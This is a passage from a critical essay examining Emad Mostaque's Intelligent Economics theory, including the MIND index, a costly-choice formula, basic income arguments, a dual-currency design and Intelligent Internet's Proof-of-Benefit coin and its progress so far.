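The cities have swapped ranks although nothing in either has changed. Moving the zero can also change a ranking based on an ordinary average if it stretches the scale, but multiplication makes low scores especially sensitive to that move.

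In Appendix C, *The MIND Dashboard*, Mostaque recommends four indicators for each capital. They include energy return on energy invested, scientific articles per head, the share of people who say that most people can be trusted, and the variety of a country's exports. He doesn't say how to scale or weight them, or where to set zero. For some, he doesn't say whether a higher value is better. For example, one Material indicator is the weight of raw materials a country uses per person, and a high figure could be a sign of wealth or waste.

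The 2026 paper gives a reason for having four capitals. Each lowers one of the three costs in Intelligence Theory, and there are four because Mostaque decides that accurate prediction needs two separate inputs, data and patterns. Even if all four are essential, that doesn't justify simply multiplying their scores, because other formulas also give zero whenever one score is zero. Examples include taking the lowest of the four scores or counting Material twice in the product.

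*MIND* (2026) is an attempt to calculate the index for 217 countries from World Bank data. It is unclear who runs the project. The text does not mention Mostaque or his company, but the project uses the name Intelligent Economics, and the story about the city includes his two proposed currencies. The project may well be independent of the company, but it is not an independent test because it starts from the MIND formula.

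The project's scores do show how much the choice of indicators and methods matters. The project sets zero at the first percentile of countries for each indicator, averages four indicators to score each capital, and then takes the geometric mean of the capitals. Only internet use and trade openness clearly carry over from Appendix C. Denmark scores 31 for Network, partly because the project counts foreign tourists in absolute numbers, which favours large countries. Mostaque's main Network indicator is social trust, which is known to be high in Denmark. Chad scores 63 for Diversity against Qatar's 22, partly because 70% of Chad's energy counts as renewable, though it comes largely from burning wood and dung. The project acknowledges this problem and says that nobody has yet validated its scores against outcomes such as well-being or state failure.

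Multiplication is not new either. The United Nations has used a geometric mean in its Human Development Index since 2010. MIND adds a different list of things to measure, but that list has not yet been shown to predict anything better.

### A formula for choice

The paper's central formula describes how people choose when thinking is costly:

ρ(x) ∝ μ(x) × e^(V(x)/τ)

Here ρ(x) is the probability of choosing option x, V(x) is its value, and τ is the price of information. The reference measure μ(x) is how likely a person would be to choose x before weighing the options. The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

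Suppose 90% of commuters drive out of habit and 10% cycle, so μ = (0.9, 0.1). Suppose also that cycling is better by one unit, so V = (0, 1). At τ = 1, driving gets a weight of 0.9 and cycling 0.1 × e, or about 0.27. Cycling's share is then 0.27 out of 1.17, or 23%. If information becomes easier to obtain and τ falls to 0.2, cycling's weight rises to about 14.8 and its share to 94%. But if nobody had ever regarded cycling as an option, its μ would be zero and no advantage could make anyone choose it.

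Mostaque derives the exponential from a condition about unrelated choices, such as a commuter's choice of how to travel and what to have for lunch. The values of the two choices add, while their probabilities multiply because the choices are independent, and an exponential turns addition into multiplication. He acknowledges that this condition is essentially an axiom the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959, and that dropping it leads to a different formula.

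The formula is well established. Christopher Sims founded the study of rational inattention, in which people ignore some information because their attention is limited, and Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived this kind of choice rule from it in 2015. Mostaque credits this work and points out that developers use the same mathematics when they train a language model on human feedback, with the original model as μ and the reward as V.

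Mostaque's new step is to read the social part of μ as doxa. He takes the word from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who used it for what a community takes so much for granted that nobody argues about it. On this reading, money, property and firms are shared expectations that people have to maintain. He calls the reading a "content claim", meaning that the mathematics does not prove it and it could be wrong.

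It is hard to test, because a suitable μ can explain almost any choice. A weak habit of cycling combined with a real advantage could explain why 23% of people cycle, but so could a stronger habit with no advantage. Making cycling one unit better would not show which explanation is right, because the formula predicts that 45% would cycle in either case. Researchers would need to measure shared expectations separately, before people learned about the options.

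Mostaque also uses doxa to explain political polarisation, which he says more evidence cannot easily repair. Suppose voters start out thinking the odds are 9 to 1 against the truth, and each piece of evidence is right 70% of the time. One correct piece improves the odds by a factor of about 2.3, so each voter still leans the wrong way, and adding more such voters doesn't help. But if each voter sees three more correct pieces than misleading ones, the odds improve by a factor of about 12.7, which is enough to change their minds. So more evidence does work in this model, unless people trust different evidence or give the truth no chance at all.

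### How the theory fits existing schools

Mostaque uses the same formula to classify the schools of economics. Neoclassical economics, with its perfectly rational agents, is the case where τ falls to zero. Behavioural economics studies people for whom τ is positive, so that habit matters. Austrian and institutional economists study how μ forms. The classification is neat, and he recovers some standard equations exactly, but describing a school's subject in his terms does not show that the school was incomplete.

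Uzwyshyn made his own comparison of Mostaque with earlier economists in September 2025, mostly in Mostaque's favour. He thinks John Maynard Keynes foresaw the problem when he asked what people would do once machines produced plenty. But he thinks Keynes's remedy, government spending, cannot create jobs if machines do the work for a two-hundredth of the price. Milton Friedman, he says, would have trusted markets to find new work for people, and might have supported a basic income through his negative income tax. Hayek argued that planners can never gather the knowledge scattered through society, but Uzwyshyn suggests that AI may now gather it better than markets do.

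The point about Keynes holds for jobs, although a government could still support demand by giving people money. The point about Hayek is much weaker. Much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind concerns local conditions and what people would give up for something, and is often unwritten. Uzwyshyn offers no evidence that AI can find it without prices. His version of Hayek also fits badly with *The Three Flows*, where Mostaque puts market exchange under Smith, and customs and institutions under Hayek.

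Uzwyshyn also contrasts Mostaque with the investor Peter Thiel, who sees monopoly profits as the source of progress. He says Mostaque expects abundant intelligence to break monopolies. Yet Mostaque's default future is Digital Feudalism, in which a few companies own the AI, so he must think that abundance alone will not break them. Uzwyshyn calls the cost figures of $70 an hour for a person and $0.36 for an AI illustrative, and he doesn't regard the thousand days as a precise prediction. Mostaque's 2026 paper does not cite the essay.

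### The promised proofs and tests

The 2026 paper provides some of the proofs that Intelligent Internet promised when it released the book, mainly for the choice formula. It does not prove that there are three flows, and it contains no new data. Mostaque says the paper's credibility depends on the logic of its derivation and on how exactly it reproduces existing equations. For new claims, he relies on internal consistency and on several fields having arrived at the same formula. He accepts that the evidence for older theories does not confirm his additions to them.

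It is less clear whether the company has published the empirical findings and code it also promised. An undated copy of the book's GitHub page, where Intelligent Internet shares its files, shows five sets of changes and no software releases. The company may have published code elsewhere.

The launch post also claims that the book shows Intelligent Economics "outperforming conventional approaches", but doesn't say which approaches, on what data or by what measure. Ugo Bardi complains in *Artificial Intelligence* that the book has no model behind it, only terms borrowed from physics, such as "attractor". The paper now supplies equations, but Mostaque has not fitted them to an economy or used them to forecast one.

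Robert Lucas warned that people change their expectations when policy changes, so old statistical patterns stop holding. In Mostaque's equations, expectations adjust gradually, at a rate he says economists can estimate. They could estimate it from one change in interest rates or taxes, use it to forecast the effects of the next, and compare the forecast's errors with a standard model's.

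## New money and a personal AI for everyone

In his 2026 paper *Intelligent Economics*, Mostaque declines to propose policy, so his remedies come from the book and the company's whitepaper. They follow from his forecast about work. He told Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that banks create most money by lending. If people can no longer earn much, few of them can borrow, and money collects with whoever owns the machines. In the *Master Plan*, he calls today's money "an IOU against future human toil". He wants to replace it with a receipt for useful work already done, and to use the new money to give everyone an AI.

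### The three futures

In *The Three Futures*, the book's sixteenth chapter, Mostaque compares society to a supercooled liquid, which stays liquid below its freezing point and then suddenly crystallizes into one of a few forms.

Mostaque's default scenario is Digital Feudalism, which he expects by 2030 because computing and networks favour the largest firms. He predicts five "digital duchies" but names only four: Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. In this scenario, a basic income covers housing, food and subscriptions, and people are too comfortable to object.

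In the Great Fragmentation, governments come to believe that the first country to build human-level AI will win forever, so they stop sharing research. Mostaque expects separate American, Chinese and European internets by 2028. He thinks this future is stable because each year apart makes the other blocs seem more threatening.

Human Symbiosis depends on the company's program, which also includes a "Guardian Lattice" of AI agents that watch over the network under human guidance. Mostaque thinks this future is unlikely. He writes that the vast majority of a hundred possible timelines end in one of the other two.

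To beat those odds, Mostaque wants to start with "Symbiotic Zones", which could be cities, companies or online networks, and make them so successful that others copy them. The strategy is modelled on nucleation, in which freezing begins at one point and spreads. He says the Renaissance spread from Florence in the same way.

Mostaque's analogy works against him, because a seed crystal grows only if the solid is more stable than the liquid around it. He calls Human Symbiosis a "narrow ridgeline" that takes constant effort to stay on, so by the same analogy a small zone in a world drifting towards feudalism would tend to dissolve. Starting small is still sensible, since a failed experiment in one city does limited harm. But a zone would have to buy chips, and probably AI models, from the companies it was meant to escape, and Mostaque doesn't explain how it would outgrow them.

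### Why not just pay a basic income?

Mostaque expects the owners of AI to be powerful enough to resist the taxes that a generous basic income would need. In a passage quoted in glia.ca's *Universal Basic Income is an opportunity for the end of Oligarchic Inequity* (2025), he predicts that basic income will instead be a "subsistence level pacification tool". His other reasons, which he gave Labenz, are that a government funded by taxes from AI companies will listen mostly to them, and that these companies reinvest so heavily that they may never show a profit to tax.

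He also made an arithmetic argument, which is much weaker than the political one. A poverty-level income for every American would cost about $5 trillion a year, which he says is the entire tax base, while all American companies together pay about $900 billion in tax. The cost is about right, since $5 trillion divided among roughly 340 million people is $14,700 each. But the net cost would be lower, because better-off households would pay part of the money back in tax. And if AI moves income from wages to profits, governments can tax profits and dividends more.

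Mostaque rejects shared ownership of AI companies on similar grounds. If OpenAI were worth $100 trillion and Americans owned 10% of it, each would hold about $29,000 in shares and receive about $1,500 a year at a 5% dividend. Stanford HAI's *A New Economic World Order May Be Based on Sovereign AI* also doubts that taxes will pay for a basic income, but proposes that every new company put 10% of its founding shares into a public fund. Over the past thirty years, such a fund would have grown to more than $9 trillion. A 5% dividend would then pay each American about $1,300 a year, also too little to live on. These sums show that a 10% share is too small, but they don't rule out shared ownership. The full dividend from Mostaque's hypothetical OpenAI would be $5 trillion a year, which equals the cost of his basic income.

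### Why two currencies?

In *A Lexicon of Intelligent Economics*, Mostaque divides the economy into atoms and bits and proposes a currency for each. Scarce Foundation Coins are meant for physical goods, and plentiful Culture Credits for things anyone can copy, such as software or lessons. People would receive the credits as an "Abundance Dividend".

*Designing the Dual Currency*, a set of notes apparently from the separate project that calculated MIND scores, makes the fullest case for the split. In its example, a software engineer earns a high income from goods that cost nothing to copy and spends it on a house, which nobody can copy. This drives up house prices, and a teacher can no longer afford one. With separate money for each kind of good, the engineer's digital income would raise house prices less.

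This fits badly with the need for a basic income. People who lose their wages need food and housing, which belong to the economy of atoms. The dividend does not replace a wage unless Culture Credits can buy them. But if people can freely exchange credits for coins, the engineer can too, and the separation fails. The notes propose a deliberately awkward exchange as a compromise, but call the exchange rate the hardest unsolved problem in the design.

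Mostaque told Labenz that people should receive new money simply for being human, and admitted that this was the part "we haven't quite figured out yet". Creating money doesn't create houses, so if people without wages are to have more of them, either builders must build more or somebody else must have less. A tax makes that transfer openly, while new money makes it through higher prices, so the second currency doesn't avoid the conflict over who must have less.

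In the whitepaper, Mostaque divides the currencies differently. Each jurisdiction issues its own Culture Credit, which lets it apply local rules on tax and privacy, and holds Foundation Coins as a reserve. If the required reserve is 20%, a jurisdiction needs $20 of coins for every $100 of credits. If the coin's price then halves, the reserve falls to 10%, and the jurisdiction must raise fees, borrow or issue fewer credits. A slump in the crypto market could therefore force it to cut people's dividend.

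The notes recommend a rule that is not in the whitepaper: credits should lose 8 to 15% of their value a year so that people spend them. Past experiments with similar money are not very encouraging. The Austrian town of Wörgl tried it in 1932, with reportedly excellent results, but the central bank stopped it after 13 months. The Chiemgauer in Bavaria has lasted more than twenty years but has only about 3,000 consumers. For a first trial with 500 people, the notes recommend ordinary money in a digital wrapper, with no blockchain and no link to computing, so even sympathetic designers would leave out most of what is new at first.

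### How computing becomes a coin

Proof-of-Benefit, as Mostaque sets it out in the whitepaper, has five steps:

1. An operator does useful computing. It can answer users' requests, train an open model, clean public data or coordinate a team of AI agents.
2. Software scores the work, and the operator produces a receipt with the score, the type of work, the time, the operator's identity and a digital fingerprint of the files.
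3. One of the National Champions puts exactly one receipt into a block, a batch of transactions waiting to join the ledger.
4. The Champions vote. The block passes if those in favour hold at least two-thirds of the stake, the money that Champions deposit as a guarantee of good behaviour.
5. The block creates new coins, 50 at first. A share goes to a treasury, which destroys some of its coins and grants the rest for more datasets, model training and infrastructure.

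The network would start with twelve Champions. If their deposits were equal, eight could approve a block, but if one Champion held more than a third of the total stake, it could stop every block. Mostaque seems to intend the deposits to be in Foundation Coins. Since coins come only from blocks that Champions have approved, he still has to explain where the first twelve would get their coins.

Mostaque told Shapira that an attacker would probably have to overcome the network's computing power to do lasting damage, as with Bitcoin. Bitcoin works this way because its miners compete by computing. Mostaque's design replaces that competition with a vote by deposit, so more chips would not make the ledger harder to attack. Shapira made the broader objection that a superintelligent AI could ignore the ledger and take over some other way. Mostaque replied that many different agents working with people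 might be more robust than a single AI, but he doubted that even full support for his plan would bring his estimate of the probability of doom below 30 or 40%.

### Can a score measure public benefit?

The receipt has no field for the amount of work, so a block creates 50 coins whether its receipt covers a small job or a large one, as long as the score clears the threshold. Operators therefore earn the most by doing the cheapest job that passes.

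The score also measures quality more than benefit. For coordinating agents, it depends on speed, accuracy and efficient use of resources, and the project must use at least three parallel tasks. This rewards an operator for splitting a simple job into three. An operator could also send itself requests and answer them well. Other Champions can challenge a receipt, and AI agents called Guardian Sentinels then rerun the check. If they prove fraud, the operator loses part of its deposit. This would catch faked work, but not real work that nobody needed. Because the service is free, there are also no paying customers to provide some evidence that it is useful.

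Mostaque would let the rules change in response. A fifteen-seat Oracle Council of AI agents, whose decisions human overseers sign, would eventually adjust the thresholds and add new kinds of benefit. When Shapira asked whether babysitting for a neighbour would earn a coin, Mostaque said "Eventually" and added that the network would begin with computing alone. That is a reasonable start because software can check computing far more easily than babysitting. Even a flawed score could direct computing to better uses than Bitcoin mining, which mostly secures Bitcoin.

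### Who gets the AI, and who pays?

Intelligent Internet describes Universal AI as three rights: to basic computing and AI models, to a personal agent that answers only to its owner, and to a shared library of open knowledge. Under Mostaque's whitepaper, anyone can open an account without an identity check, and each Champion must give every citizen in its jurisdiction a minimum amount of AI use per day. People can get more by proving they are a unique person or by lending their computer's spare capacity. They can also connect a commercial model that they pay for themselves.

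With twelve Champions, the promise would at first cover only the places they serve. Mostaque limits each person to one account, but without an identity check one person could open a thousand accounts and collect the daily allowance on each. He relies on keeping the allowance small to limit this abuse, and that also limits what honest users get.

The Champions pay for the computing and recover the cost by selling the coins they earn, so the money comes from whoever buys the coins. Mostaque told Labenz that this would continue until governments catch up, "and then the government funds everything". In the long run, Universal AI therefore depends on taxes, which he says cannot support a basic income. The two positions are compatible because Universal AI would cost far less.

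Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the twelve Champions serves 10 million people and gives each person 100,000 tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). At $1 per million tokens, that costs 10 cents a day per person, or $365 million a year per Champion. Buyers would have to spend about $4.4 billion a year on new coins to cover all twelve.

### How fast would the coins appear?

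Foundation Coins follow Bitcoin's schedule when counted in blocks. The reward starts at 50 coins and halves every 210,000 blocks (two "epochs" of 105,000). The first period therefore creates 50 × 210,000 = 10.5 million coins, the next 5.25 million, and so on towards 21 million. Mostaque says that the reward halves twice as fast as Bitcoin's, but Bitcoin also halves every 210,000 blocks, so this would be true only if the network produced blocks twice as fast as Bitcoin does.

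Bitcoin's blocks come about every ten minutes, so its reward halves roughly every four years. Mostaque does not set a block time. Five-minute blocks would give a halving every two years:

| Years after launch | Share of coins issued, halving every two years | Share issued at Bitcoin's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| 12 | 98.4% | 87.5% |

He writes that slightly more than 99% of the coins will exist after about twelve years. With two-year halvings, the supply would pass 99% after about thirteen and a half years. The error is small, and slightly faster blocks would fix it.

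A bigger problem is that fast issuance favours whoever joins first, although he wants it to spread ownership broadly before better hardware widens inequality. If twelve Champions shared the first two years' coins equally, each would receive 875,000, before the treasury took its share. If a country joined after six years, only 2.6 million coins would be left to issue. A hundred Champions sharing those equally would each receive about 26,000 over all the remaining years.

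Mostaque's reply is citizen ownership, and he told Labenz that he planned to value each Champion at a dollar and give all its shares to the country's citizens. This would spread the coins widely within the first twelve countries but would do nothing for the others. The whitepaper's rules for admitting Champions also do not include citizen ownership; they cover deposits, hardware and expected service.

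### Who would buy the coin?

Labenz asked Mostaque this question twice. In the earlier interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*, he asked whether holders could redeem their coins for anything. Mostaque said no, and that people would hold them as they hold Bitcoin, in this case as a hedge against AI disrupting the economy. In September 2025, Mostaque added that buyers could direct their money to computing for cancer or Alzheimer's research and see how many people they had helped.

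Labenz said in the first interview that he intended to buy a few tokens because he wanted the project to succeed, not for a financial return. Someone with that motive could instead donate to a charity that runs computers for medical research. An investor needs a reason to expect the price to rise. Helping people might make the coin more trusted, as Mostaque hopes, but patients could use the free medical AI without owning the coin.

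In the whitepaper, Mostaque calls each coin "collateralized" by useful computing. But collateral is normally something a lender can seize, and this computing is already finished when the coin is created. A coin that can't be redeemed can still have value, as Bitcoin does. The design also creates some demand, because people need coins for transaction fees, Champions need them for deposits, and jurisdictions need them for reserves. But that demand grows only once people are using the network, and the network needs coin sales to pay for its computers.

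The halvings add to the pressure. In the example above, each Champion earns 437,500 coins a year at first and must sell them for about $834 each to cover its costs. After two years it earns half as many, so either the price must double or the cost of the service must halve. Mostaque told Shapira that the price of AI was falling by a factor of ten to a hundred each year. That would easily offset the halving if people were content with the same service, but they will probably want better models too.

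He also told Labenz that all proceeds from coin sales would go to good causes. This seems inconsistent with the whitepaper, in which the treasury gets only a share of each reward. Buyers who later resell their coins also keep the money.

The whitepaper does not yet set several numbers that would decide whether any of this works, including the Champions' deposits and penalties, the treasury's share, how much of that share the treasury destroys, the reserve behind Culture Credits and the daily AI allowance. Until the allowance is set, nobody can say what Universal AI would cost or whether it would be worth having.

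### What exists so far

Intelligent Internet has released AI software that is free to download. In its April 2026 review, OYM Research, which rates decentralised AI projects, counted nine models and twenty datasets, as well as II-Agent. Intelligent Internet's small medical model averages about 70% on ten medical benchmarks and runs on a home computer. Mostaque told Labenz that it outperforms human doctors, but benchmark scores don't establish that, and OYM Research notes that the model is not intended for clinical use. He also planned to release a free app in 2026 to check any diagnosis in any language, but it is unclear whether the app has come out.

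The monetary system was still only a design in April. OYM Research found no ledger, coin, Champions or test network, and no public funding for a company of about 18 people. It praised Proof-of-Benefit as a credible idea but rated the project "Avoid". It also warned of an unofficial token on the Solana blockchain with the ticker "II". There is no sign that the company has launched its own coin since then.

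Mostaque now seems to give the coin a lower priority. He told Shapira in 2026 that there was a "whole crypto angle", "but who knows if we'll get there with the time that we have". He said it was more important to make the AI available to everyone. He also promised to announce "state champions" soon, again with shares for every citizen.

The closest thing to a government partner is the Future Investment Initiative, which is run by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund and is working with the company on SAGE, the policy system. When Shapira asked for a particular organisation that would show its value, Mostaque named none of the nations he says have lined up. He expected the first few dozen institutions to have SAGE around June 2026 and everyone else in September. It is unclear whether the company met those dates.

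The whitepaper's timetable has five phases, from publishing the code to having one Champion per nation. In April 2026, nine months after publishing the whitepaper, the company had not yet completed the first phase, which ends with the launch of a test network.
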